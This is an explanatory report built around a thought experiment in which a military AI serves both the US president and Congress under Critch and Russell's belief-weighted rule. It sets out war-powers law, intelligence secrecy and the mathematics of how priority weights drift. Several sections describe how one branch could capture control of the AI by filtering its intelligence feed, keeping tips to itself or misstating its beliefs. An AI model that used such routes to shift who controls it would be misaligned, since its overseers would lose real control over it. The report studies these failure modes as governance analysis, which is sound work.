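# How control of intelligence could become control of a military AI shared by president and Congress

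## A military AI that serves both the president and Congress

The US Constitution divides the power to make war. The president commands the armed forces, while Congress declares war, pays for the forces and writes the rules that govern them. Executive officials, who answer to the president, currently buy military artificial intelligence (AI), test it and give it orders. A shared AI could instead act for both branches and weigh the aims of each, but it would need a rule for cases where they disagree. One such rule, supported by a mathematical argument, gives more influence to whichever branch has better predicted what the AI later observes. But one branch supplies most of what a military AI observes, so that branch might gain control of the system without any change in the law.

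Suppose the shared AI runs a group of unmanned vessels near a strait, and has an hour to decide whether to intercept an approaching cargo ship. The president's advisers think the ship is carrying sea mines to a hostile government and want it stopped. Majorities in both chambers of Congress think the cargo is probably commercial, and fear that boarding the ship will start a war they have not authorized. The AI's only information is satellite images, intercepted radio traffic and a summary by intelligence analysts, all of which come through agencies that answer to the president. According to one report, the ship was alongside a foreign naval vessel the night before. The president's advisers had thought such a meeting likely and Congress had not, so the AI now gives the president's aims more weight. Perhaps it should, since the advisers were right about the meeting. But Congress cannot tell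 whether the agencies also had a report that never reached the AI, from port inspectors who had opened the containers and found tractor parts.

This is a thought experiment, though the law and current military programs it draws on are real. No publicly known military AI answers to two branches of government, and no published work appears to apply the weighting rule to the president and Congress. Claims about how such a system would behave are inferences from the mathematics and from how the two institutions work.

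### The basic terms

A *principal* is a person or institution on whose behalf the AI acts. This AI has two principals, the executive (the president and the officials who act at the president's direction) and the legislature. The intelligence agencies belong to the executive branch, but their interests sometimes differ from those of the White House, so this report sometimes names them separately.

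A principal's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns, when the AI is set up, to what the AI will later observe. The idea is familiar to the executive, since intelligence agencies already write estimates with probabilities attached. A prior for Congress would be harder to settle, because its two chambers and 535 voting members disagree with one another. Somebody would have to decide whose forecasts count as the legislature's, and the choice would matter a good deal. A committee could write them, or the chambers could vote on them.

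The *intelligence feed* is the stream of reports, sensor data and assessments the AI receives as observations. A *priority weight* is the share a principal's goals receive in the AI's decisions, and the two weights sum to one. Suppose each branch starts with a weight of 0.5, and the prior probability of the night meeting is 60 percent for the executive and 40 percent for the legislature. Under the rule that follows from a theorem by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, the report of the meeting changes the executive's weight to 0.6 and the legislature's to 0.4.

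When a *belief-weighted AI*, the kind that follows the theorem, finds the executive better informed, it relies more on the executive's facts and also gives more weight to the executive's goals. A president who is right about ships therefore gains a larger say in whether stopping ships is worth the risk of war. An ordinary advisory system would also rely more on the executive's facts, but it would keep serving the aims its designers gave it.

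The design is meant to move the weights. *Drift* refers only to a movement of priority weight toward one principal that an informed outsider could have predicted. An outsider who knew that the agencies forward reports that support the White House and withhold the rest could predict which way the weights would move. Drift can also occur without bad faith. If the executive reads better sources before it records its prior, an outsider who knew this would expect it to gain weight.

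### The division of war powers

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise armies and maintain a navy, and to make rules for both. The government can't spend money from the Treasury without an appropriation, and Congress may not fund an army for more than two years at a time. Article I also gives Congress power to make rules "concerning Captures on Land and Water," which comes close to the case of the cargo ship. Article II makes the president commander in chief. The framers meant to let the president repel sudden attacks, but presidents of both parties have since claimed much more power, ordering limited strikes and raids on their own authority. The limits of this power remain unclear, partly because courts have mostly declined to rule on them.

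The two branches have given conflicting directions about ships before. In 1799, during an undeclared naval war with France, Congress authorized the Navy to seize American ships sailing *to* French ports. John Adams's administration instructed captains to seize ships sailing *from* French ports as well. Captain George Little seized the *Flying Fish* as it sailed from a French port. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held Little liable for damages because a president's instructions could not legalize a seizure that Congress had not authorized. A shared AI would be in a similar position, but a court would have more trouble reviewing its actions. Instead of comparing an order with a statute, the court would have to examine two sets of goals and a pair of weights that had changed since anyone last voted on them.

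Congress does not command anyone in the field. It influences a war through money, legislation, the Senate's confirmation of senior officers, and oversight, meaning hearings, subpoenas and requests for documents. It can deny funding for a specific intelligence activity, and under the sections of the U.S. Code that follow *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, an intelligence agency may not then spend any available funds on that activity.

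The War Powers Resolution of 1973 was meant to set a time limit on military operations that Congress has not approved. A president who sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves the operation or extends the period, with up to 30 more days if a safe withdrawal requires it. The original law also let Congress order a withdrawal by a resolution that the president could not veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court struck down that kind of provision, and most lawyers assume the withdrawal provision is invalid too. Congress therefore needs, in practice, a two-thirds vote in both chambers to stop a war that the president wants to continue.

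### Who holds the intelligence

The executive's control over secret information rests on constitutional arguments and presidential orders. The case that executive lawyers cite most is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost a laborer's job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance, and the Supreme Court held that a civil service board could not review the merits of the denial. The Court also said that the president's authority to classify information and control access to it comes primarily from the Constitution and exists without any grant from Congress.

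How far that reaches is contested. In *Egan*, the Court was deciding what a statute allowed an administrative board to review, and its opinion left room for cases where Congress "specifically has provided otherwise." Congress has legislated on secrecy, most obviously in the Atomic Energy Act, which sets its own rules for nuclear weapons data. *Egan* is good authority for the view that the president needs no permission from Congress to run a classification system, but much weaker authority for the view that Congress may not regulate one.

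For now the rules come from the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), an executive order that Barack Obama signed. It is still in force, and the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, relied on it when announcing new appeal procedures in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Under the order, only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials whom they or the president designate may classify information in the first place. The permitted subjects include military plans, weapons systems, operations and intelligence sources. A person who wants access needs a favorable decision from an agency head, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know," which the order defines as a determination within the executive branch. Members of Congress, unlike their staff,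 do not go through the clearance process, but they still have to get the document from whoever holds it.

Several of the order's finer provisions would matter for a shared AI:

- An agency that produces a report can mark it so that nobody passes it on without that agency's consent. An intelligence agency could therefore keep a report from the Pentagon as well as from Congress.
- A handful of cabinet-level officials can create special access programs, which restrict especially sensitive information to a small group. A separate statute obliges the Pentagon to report on its own such programs to the defense committees.
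- Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new. Combining facts is most of what a military AI does with its feed, so its picture of the cargo ship could be secret even if every input were public.

The order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or error, or to prevent embarrassment, but the executive branch enforces this limit on itself. People who already have authorized access may challenge a classification, first within the agency and then before an appeals panel whose members come from executive departments and the National Archives. The president can overrule the panel. According to ISOO, more than 1,200 appeals were waiting in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed its own deadline to respond. Such a slow procedure is little help when an AI makes a decision in an hour. Meanwhile,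 the Pentagon is trying to speed up its handling of sensitive information with a pilot program that Lawrence (2026) describes in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*.

### What the executive must tell Congress

Congress has responded to executive secrecy by requiring the executive branch to inform it. The broadest requirement is that the president keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, this includes significant activities that the agencies anticipate but have not begun, and significant intelligence failures. The requirement grew out of press disclosures of intelligence abuses in the 1970s.

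The rules are more detailed for covert action, meaning operations to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. Under the U.S. Code, the president must first sign a written finding that the operation is necessary, and must normally report the finding to the intelligence committees before the operation starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests," the president may report it only to the "Gang of Eight," who are the party leaders of the House and Senate and the chairs and ranking minority members of the two intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* dates this arrangement to 1980. The president must tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and describe it in general terms. Within 180 days, the president must either give all committee members access to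 the finding or give the eight leaders a new statement of reasons for restricting it. The statute does not limit how often the president may renew the restriction. The statute also covers cases with no advance notice, in which the president must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

Even the agencies' ordinary duty to inform the committees and hand over requested material applies only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. The agencies make that judgment first, so a committee that disagrees has to argue about a document it has not seen.

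The covert action rules would not cover the cargo ship if the Navy stopped it openly, because the statutory definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities and routine support for them. This exclusion has caused friction for years. The Congressional Research Service (2018) recorded the complaint that the Defense Department labels some operations as preparation for possible future combat, and so escapes the stricter oversight that the intelligence committees apply to very similar work. Congress has also weakened its own position in some ways. The same report noted that the intelligence committees authorize programs but do not control the money for them, and that House members serve on their committee for at most eight years, which may keep them from developing deep expertise.

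The War Powers Resolution contains the main disclosure rule for open military operations. The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and must send a written report within 48 hours after. The report must give the circumstances that made the action necessary, the legal authority for it, and its estimated scope and duration. Executive officials write the report from intelligence that executive agencies collected, and the interception is over by the time Congress receives it.

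The duty also depends on whether there were "hostilities" to report. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that the air campaign in Libya no longer counted as hostilities for the 60-day clock, in part because US forces faced little danger. That argument extends rather easily to uncrewed vessels, and a president who accepted it could use a fleet of them for months without starting the clock.

Congress can always ask for more information, and in the cargo ship case it might well bypass the agencies and ask the company that built the AI what the system had received. But in November 2026, Donald Trump directed federal contractors to consult the administration about congressional inquiries and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026).

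### How the military commands AI today

By statute, the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders, the senior officers who run operations in a region or for a particular function, unless the president directs otherwise. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command," and defined the chain as the succession of individuals through whom authority, direction and control pass "to accomplish a lawful objective." Congress is not in that chain, but it writes the statutes that help determine which objectives are lawful, and it controls the budget.

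The rest of the memorandum follows the same pattern. It requires military AI to be "steerable," meaning that people can shape the system's internal behavior to pursue a given set of objectives, and in practice the executive sets those objectives. No company or adversary may be able to disable or alter a system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum requires agencies that make an exception to its contracting rules to tell two White House advisers, but it doesn't require them to tell Congress.

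The main internal rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive does not ban such weapons, as a former official whose office rewrote it stressed in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). For some kinds, it adds two reviews by senior defense officials, one before development and one before fielding. All weapons must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," a phrase with no agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. That article also says it is unclear where the directive places AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step operations. The shared AI in the ship example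 would be such an agent. Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but no new version appears to be public as of early December.

The systems under this chain of command are multiplying quickly. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, described military AI as a race and called for an "AI-first" fighting force. At a Senate hearing in May, Joni Ernst, who chairs an Armed Services subcommittee, said the request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would rise from $225 million in fiscal 2026 to $55 billion in fiscal 2027, roughly 240 times as much. According to The Cipher Brief, Ernst then asked whether the 2023 directive was keeping pace, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, answered that it "absolutely needs updating."

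The Pentagon also wants to put its scattered drone programs under a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. A four-star officer would lead the command, which would support the commanders responsible for regions such as the Pacific, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). The target in an internal memo of November 30 is for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027.

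Sources disagree on how much of this requires Congress. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, writes that a new combatant command requires a statute. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, and that only special budget and buying powers may need legislation. The second account is probably more accurate, because Trump re-established US Space Command that way in 2019. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander. According to the November memo, if Congress does not pass the legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

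Lawmakers oversee these systems largely by asking questions. In a June letter requesting a "timely response," Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon, among other things, whether the autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm (Gallego 2026). In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had helped select an Iranian elementary school that a US missile probably struck on the first day of the war with Iran. The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation when Military Times covered a later congressional hearing on military AI.

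### Why anyone would propose joint control

The best argument for a shared AI is that Congress's existing checks are too slow. They operate over weeks or budget years, and even the 48-hour report arrives after the shooting. At the hearing that Military Times covered, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that AI has cut military decisions from hours to minutes in the war in Ukraine. If the decision to intercept a ship takes minutes, Congress has to get its view of the risks into the system beforehand for that view to count.

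A president who orders a doubtful operation today depends on many officers and analysts, some of whom may object or later testify. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the same hearing that information about military AI has often come from reporters and whistleblowers rather than from the government. An operation that machines mostly carry out has fewer potential witnesses. Giving Congress a share in the machine's goals would replace some of the restraint that those officers and analysts now provide.

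The constitutional objections are serious. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* that one person should direct a war, and the commander-in-chief clause reflects that view. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not use a power of removal to keep control over an officer who executes the laws. An AI that took continuing direction from Congress while it ran naval operations would probably fail for similar reasons. A more modest design might survive. Congress could use its power to make rules for the armed forces to write its aims into the system once, in a statute the president signs. The weights would then change by a formula both branches had accepted, with no further votes.

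Such a formula might appeal to both branches because, unlike a fixed half-and-half split, it takes into account that they disagree about what is true as well as about what they want. The executive is confident that the ship carries mines, so it would accept less influence if the ship carries tractor parts in return for more if it carries mines. Congress is confident of the opposite and would gladly accept the reverse. Each expects to gain by its own estimate, so both might sign, even though the executive's agencies would be the ones reporting what was on the ship.

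## How accurate prediction earns a principal priority

The simplest way for one AI to serve two branches is to fix each branch's share of influence in advance. The standard argument for fixed shares comes from economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

A principal's *utility function* gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. Its *expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the principal thinks each outcome is. A *policy* is a complete plan for what the AI will do after any series of observations. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would raise one principal's expected utility without lowering the other's, with each calculated from that principal's own beliefs.

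Harsanyi's theorem covers principals who want different things but agree on the probabilities. For them, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes the expected value of a fixed weighted sum:

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

Here U₁ and U₂ are the two utility functions, and w₁ and w₂ are the priority weights. The principals bargain over the weights once, and the AI never changes them.

The president's advisers and Congress do not agree on the probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) showed that fixed weights can then leave both principals worse off than they need to be. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each of them gets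 20. The robot could instead bet on the color, giving the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Both prefer this policy because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from it.

No fixed pair of weights produces that policy. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30 times her weight, while an even split always scores 20. The robot therefore gives Alice every cake, red or green, if her weight is above two-thirds, gives Bob every cake if her weight is below one-third, and splits every cake if her weight is in between. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, the robot could break the tie by color, but then either Alice or Bob would never get more than half a cake. Both can expect 27 only if the weights depend on what the robot sees.

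### The theorem

Critch and Russell worked out what that dependence has to be. After any series of observations, the AI chooses the action that maximizes this sum:

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂]

P₁(observations) is the probability the first principal's prior gave to everything the AI has observed so far, given the AI's actions. E₁[U₁] is the first principal's expected utility from the action, under that principal's beliefs after those observations. The other terms are the same quantities for the second principal. Every Pareto-optimal policy follows this rule for some pair of starting weights, and any policy that follows it with both starting weights above zero is Pareto-optimal. Each principal's current priority weight is their starting weight times the probability their prior gave to the observations, divided by the sum of that product for both principals.

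With equal starting weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9, which is above two-thirds, so the robot gives her all of it. If Alice had been only 60 percent sure of red and Bob only 60 percent sure of green, a red cake would raise her weight only to 0.6, and the robot would split the cake. Splitting is right in that case because the bet would have been worth only 18 to each of them, less than the 20 from a split.

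The weights depend on the *likelihood ratio*, the probability one principal gave to an observation divided by the probability the other gave to it. An observation to which both gave the same probability leaves the weights unchanged. If the two principals share all their beliefs, the ratio is always one, so the weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's fixed sum. The theorem also assumes that each principal knows the other's prior and still sees no reason to change its own, which is a strong assumption when one of them has secret information.

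### Why the theorem holds

The proof represents each possible policy as a point on a graph, with the executive's expected utility on one axis and the legislature's on the other, each calculated from that branch's own beliefs. The AI may also choose between policies at random before it starts, which fills the gaps between the points to form a shape with no dents. Every Pareto-optimal policy lies on the outer edge of that shape, and every point on that edge maximizes some weighted sum of the two expected utilities. These expected utilities are calculated before the AI observes anything, and the weights on them never change.

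The next step treats the weights as the probabilities of an imaginary coin toss whose result is hidden from the AI. With probability w₁, the world works as the executive believes *and* the executive's goals are the right ones to pursue. With probability w₂, both are true of the legislature. The AI's expected success here equals the weighted sum from the first step, so serving two principals becomes an ordinary problem with one uncertain fact. To solve it, the AI estimates how the coin landed by applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to its observations. If it receives a report that the executive considered more likely than the legislature did, the executive's side of the coin becomes more probable, and so the AI gives the executive's goals more weight.

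The proof works even if nobody believes in the coin. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, calls the coin a fiction and notes that many people would see a mistake in tying what *is* the case to what *ought* to be done. But the proof clarifies that when a branch loses weight, the AI is still carrying out the agreement both branches made at the start, so Congress could not complain that anyone had changed the terms.

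### Three hostile reports

Suppose the AI near the strait receives one report a day on foreign naval activity, either "hostile" or "quiet." Each report has an 80 percent chance of being hostile under the executive's prior and a 50 percent chance under the legislature's. Both branches treat the reports as independent. A new cargo ship arrives after each report, and before the next report, the AI must either intercept it or let it pass. Intercepting a ship is worth +4 to the executive and −12 to the legislature, and letting it pass is worth 0 to both. These values already reflect what each branch thinks may be on board, and the reports do not change them.

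The AI intercepts when 4 times the executive's weight is more than 12 times the legislature's, which happens when the executive's weight passes 0.75. The odds are the executive's weight divided by the legislature's. A hostile report multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a quiet report multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

| Reports so far | Odds | Executive's weight | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
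| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | Let the ship pass |
| One hostile | 1.60 | 0.62 | Let the ship pass |
| Two hostile | 2.56 | 0.72 | Let the ship pass |
| Three hostile | 4.10 | 0.80 | Intercept |
| Three hostile, then one quiet | 1.64 | 0.62 | Let the ship pass |

One quiet report costs the executive nearly as much as two hostile reports gain it, because the executive made the bolder forecast.

The threshold depends on how strongly each branch says it feels about the outcomes. If Congress exaggerated the harm of an interception, reporting −24 instead of −12, the executive would need a weight of about 0.86, which would take four hostile reports in a row instead of three. Critch lists honest reporting of beliefs and goals among the problems that the theorem does not solve.

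### Accuracy buys priority for goals

In this example, an AI that relied on the executive's forecasts but weighted both branches' goals equally would never intercept a ship. An interception would score 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 12 = −4, even after three hostile reports.

The belief-weighted AI does intercept, but it evaluates each principal's goals by that principal's own beliefs, so it never uses the executive's forecasts to judge what an interception would mean for the legislature. Even after three hostile reports, it accepts the legislature's view that boarding a ship might start a war, but gives that fear less weight. Critch concedes that this is a little counterintuitive, but points out that Pareto optimality requires it. If two principals refuse to let the weights shift this way, they give up some agreement that both would prefer.

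The forecasts also do not need to be related to the decision. Neither Alice nor Bob cared about the color of the cake, but the color still determined who ate it. A branch could gain weight by better predicting the weather over the strait, then use that weight in a decision about war.

### Why each branch expects not to lose

Before the first report arrives, each branch expects its own weight to rise. The executive sees an 80 percent chance that its weight will rise to 0.62 and a 20 percent chance that it will fall to 0.29, for an average of about 0.55. The legislature thinks its weight is equally likely to fall to 0.38 or rise to 0.71, also an average of about 0.55. They can't both be right, because the weights sum to one. An observer who put the chance of a hostile report at 65 percent, halfway between the executive's 80 and the legislature's 50, would expect no change on average.

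Each branch would be this optimistic with any numbers. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) proved that Bayesian updating never lowers, on average, the probability of whatever is actually true. Each branch thinks its own prior is the true one, so each expects its weight to hold steady or rise. The executive expects the odds against it after one report to average 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1, the same as before the report. Its weight falls more and more slowly as those odds rise, so on average the gains from good reports outweigh the losses from bad ones.

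More weight is not the same as a better outcome, though. If interceptions were the only thing at stake, Congress would be foolish to agree to moving weights. At equal weights every ship already goes free, so Congress could only lose. It would need something in return. Suppose the AI also decides whether to keep a naval patrol close to the strait, which is worth +6 to the executive and −4 to the legislature. At equal weights the patrol stays, and the AI withdraws it if the executive's weight falls below 0.4. After three reports, the possibilities are:

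| Hostile reports out of three | Executive's weight | What the AI does | Chance, according to the executive | Chance, according to the legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.80 | Intercepts and keeps the patrol | 51% | 12.5% |
| Two | 0.51 | Keeps the patrol only | 38% | 37.5% |
| One or none | 0.20 or less | Withdraws the patrol and lets the ship pass | 10% | 50% |

With fixed equal weights, the AI would keep the patrol and let the ship pass, which is worth 6 to the executive and −4 to the legislature. Both prefer the moving weights, under which the executive expects 7.4 and the legislature expects −3.5, each by its own beliefs.

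Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee a deal this balanced because, as Critch notes, a policy that serves one principal and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal. The branches would still have to bargain over the starting weights, and each would compare the result with what it could get without a shared AI.

### How fast the weights move

How the weights change depends on how often the reports are actually hostile. This is easier to see with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Each hostile report adds about 0.47 to the logarithm of the executive's odds, and each quiet report subtracts about 0.92. If a fraction q of the reports are hostile, the logarithm changes by an average of 0.47q − 0.92(1 − q) per report.

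The same quantity has a more useful form. *Relative entropy*, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly a forecast fits the true probabilities. To compute it, divide the true probability of each possible report by the forecast probability, take the logarithm, and average the results using the true probabilities. A perfect forecast has a relative entropy of zero, and every other forecast has a positive one. Subtracting the executive's relative entropy from the legislature's cancels the true probabilities inside the logarithms and leaves the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio. So the rate of drift, measured in log odds per report, is:

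relative entropy of the legislature's prior − relative entropy of the executive's prior

QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online economics lecture, derives the same formula for two traders who disagree.

If 80 percent of reports really are hostile, the executive's relative entropy is zero and the legislature's is 0.19. Twenty typical reports, 16 hostile and 4 quiet, raise the executive's weight from 0.5 to about 0.98. If only half of reports are hostile, the legislature's relative entropy is zero and the executive's is 0.22, and 20 typical reports lower the executive's weight from 0.5 to about 0.01. Someone who knew the true rate could predict either shift, but not the order of the reports.

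One branch can gain nearly all the priority even if both branches' forecasts are wrong. If 70 percent of reports are hostile, the executive's forecast is 10 points too high and the legislature's is 20 points too low. The executive's weight then reaches almost 0.75 after 20 typical reports and 0.90 after 40, and it approaches one in the long run. The break-even rate, at which neither branch has a lasting advantage, is about 66 percent. At exactly that rate, the weights keep fluctuating, and over a long enough period each branch will at times hold nearly all the priority. At any other rate, even a modest difference in accuracy eventually gives one branch almost complete control.

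### The same result in markets

Economists had seen this pattern in financial markets. In the early 1950s, Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman suggested that competition rewards people who act as if they understood the world correctly, and later economists applied the idea to investors. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proved a version of it. In any Pareto-optimal division of goods over time, whether a consumer survives or ends up with nothing in the long run depends only on how accurate their beliefs are and how patient they are, meaning how much they value the future relative to the present.

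The match with the AI is exact in one simple case. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes traders who are equally patient, have logarithmic utility, and invest in securities that pay off in one of two possible states of the world. Each trader splits their investment between the two states in proportion to the probabilities they assign them. When a state occurs, the ratio between two traders' wealth is multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The AI updates the ratio between two principals' priority weights in the same way.

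*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains why the losers end up with nothing. Over an endless run of events, each trader gives zero probability to nearly all the sequences that a trader with different beliefs considers possible. Each is happy to sell everything it would own in those sequences to get more in the ones it believes in, so only the trader with correct beliefs owns anything in the sequence that happens. The two branches would trade influence over the AI in the same way. A Congress that is sure half the reports will be quiet would give up nearly all its say in a world where four out of five are hostile, because it would expect to lose almost nothing by doing so.

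Congress could protect itself by starting out less sure of how often reports are hostile. Suppose it treated every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely and used the reports to narrow the range. After 20 typical reports in a world where 80 percent are hostile, the executive's weight would be about 0.82 instead of 0.98. This fits Blume and Easley's finding that markets favor people who learn from evidence, provided that the truth is among the possibilities they started with. They also found that, among people who learn, those who start with a smaller range have the advantage because they have less to learn. The executive, with nothing left to learn, would still gain weight slowly, reaching about 0.93 after 200 reports.

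In these markets, a patient trader with mediocre forecasts can outlast an impatient trader with excellent ones. Critch and Russell's theorem allows utility functions of any form, so impatience would also affect each principal's influence over the AI. If the executive valued each later decision at 80 percent of the one before, while the legislature valued them all equally, the executive's influence would shrink over time even if its prior were perfect. Nobody is that impatient from one day to the next, but the executive may well be the less patient of the two because presidents leave office while Congress continues.

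The market result can fail when markets are *incomplete*, meaning that traders can't bet on every possible event. Blume and Easley give the example of wildly optimistic traders who drive up the price of an asset. More accurate traders reasonably respond by saving less, and they eventually disappear from the market. A law that let the AI's weights respond to only some kinds of observation would also limit the bets between the branches, so the branch that predicts better might not gain priority.

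### A small experiment

The rule has been tested in software at least once. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) used a simulated frozen lake, a grid on which an agent moves one square at a time. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach Goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach Goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery, so that one move in five would send the agent to the wrong square. The researchers computed a policy for the combined problem, with the imaginary coin, and ran it in a world matching each principal's belief.

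In the world without slipping, the agent set off toward Goal 2. Each successful move slightly raised Principal 1's weight relative to Principal 2's, because Principal 1 had given success a probability of 1 and Principal 2 had given it 0.8. After eight successes in a row, the odds had shifted toward Principal 1 by a factor of about six, and the agent turned toward Goal 1. In the slippery world, the first move failed. Principal 1 had considered that impossible, so its weight dropped to zero, and no later success could have restored it. Whoever writes the legislature's prior would therefore be wise not to give any outcome a probability of zero.

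This is a toy problem, and the reviews that the machine learning conference NIPS (2018) published with the paper point out its limits. The grid was small, and the agent always knew exactly where it was, although the theorem also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings. One reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer an agreement that seems fair. The reviewer also doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough.

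The patrol example suggests that a principal can gain by misstating its beliefs, although another reviewer liked the idea that the rule discourages cheating because a principal gains by describing the world accurately. Suppose the legislature believes that 50 percent of reports will be hostile but tells the AI 60 percent. Three hostile reports then raise the executive's weight only to 0.70, so the AI doesn't intercept, and it still withdraws the patrol whenever two or more reports are quiet. Based on its true beliefs, the legislature expects −2 from this lie, compared with −3.5 from telling the truth.

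Desai and colleagues also looked at how the losing principal would judge its prospects, since a principal that expects to lose may be tempted to stop cooperating. At each step they simulated 100 continuations of the run in the world the losing principal believed in. In the slippery world, Principal 1 could tell immediately that the agent would never reach Goal 1. In the other world, Principal 2's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply.

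Congress could easily end up in Principal 2's position. After two hostile reports, its weight would have fallen to 0.28, but the AI would still be letting every ship pass, and a legislator who watched only the ships would see nothing wrong. After the third report, the AI would board a ship. Congress might then try to cut off the system's funding, but the theorem doesn't cover principals who can intervene once the AI is running, a case Critch and Russell left for future work.

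## Better access to intelligence and better predictions

Even if the executive hides and distorts nothing, it still has satellites, intercepted messages and paid informants, while Congress mostly has hearings and public reporting. Whether this advantage gives the executive priority depends largely on when the AI collects the forecasts it scores.

### Fixed priors and renewed forecasts

Under Critch and Russell's theorem, the AI scores only the priors that the principals held when they created it. Such a prior can give one probability for a hostile report after a quiet week and another after a tense one, so its predictions can change with what the AI observes, but not with anything else. If an informant later tells the executive something, the prior that the AI scores stays the same, and the tip can affect the weights only if someone passes it to the AI.

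A designer could instead have the AI ask both branches for a new forecast every day, then multiply each branch's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. There are good practical reasons to do this: nobody can write down in advance a sensible probability for every series of reports over several years, and a coup or a new class of submarine would soon make an earlier prior out of date. However, the theorem does not cover this design, because the new forecasts draw on information that the AI never sees.

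Suppose half of the reports from the strait are hostile, in no predictable order, and both branches know this. After the AI starts work, the executive recruits a clerk at the foreign navy's headquarters. Each evening the clerk says whether the next day's report will be hostile, and is right four times out of five. If both branches start with a weight of 0.5 and would agree about the clerk's reliability, the results after 20 typical reports are:

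| Design | Who hears the clerk's tips | Executive's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priors | The executive only | 0.50 |
| Fixed priors | The executive and the AI | 0.50 |
| Renewed forecasts | The executive only | 0.98 |
| Renewed forecasts | Both branches | 0.50 |

With fixed priors, the executive gains no weight by keeping the clerk's tips to itself, because its prior still gives every report a 50 percent chance of being hostile. Sharing the tips with the AI doesn't change the weights either, since both priors predict the tips equally well, but it lets the AI make better decisions for both branches. With renewed forecasts, the executive puts the chance of a hostile report at 80 percent on some days and 20 percent on others, while Congress always puts it at 50. The executive ends up with nearly all the weight, even though Congress was right that about half the reports would be hostile.

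The logarithm of the executive's odds rises by an average of 0.19 per report. This average is the *mutual information* between the tips and the reports, which measures how much a tip reduces uncertainty about the report that follows. If the clerk were right only six times in ten, the average rise would be 0.02 per report, but the executive's weight would still reach about 0.88 after 100 typical reports.

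Renewed forecasts also remove the optimism that makes moving weights attractive to both branches. With fixed priors, each branch expects its own weight to hold steady or rise. Once Congress knows that the executive has a source as good as the clerk, both branches expect the executive's weight to average 0.55 after the first report, so Congress expects its own weight to fall.

Even with fixed priors, a secret can still help the executive if the executive has it when writing its prior and it concerns something lasting. For example, if a stolen plan shows that the foreign navy will patrol aggressively for the next year, the executive can write 80 percent where Congress writes 50. A president would therefore have reason to finish a thorough intelligence review before signing, and Congress would have reason to ask for the same briefing.

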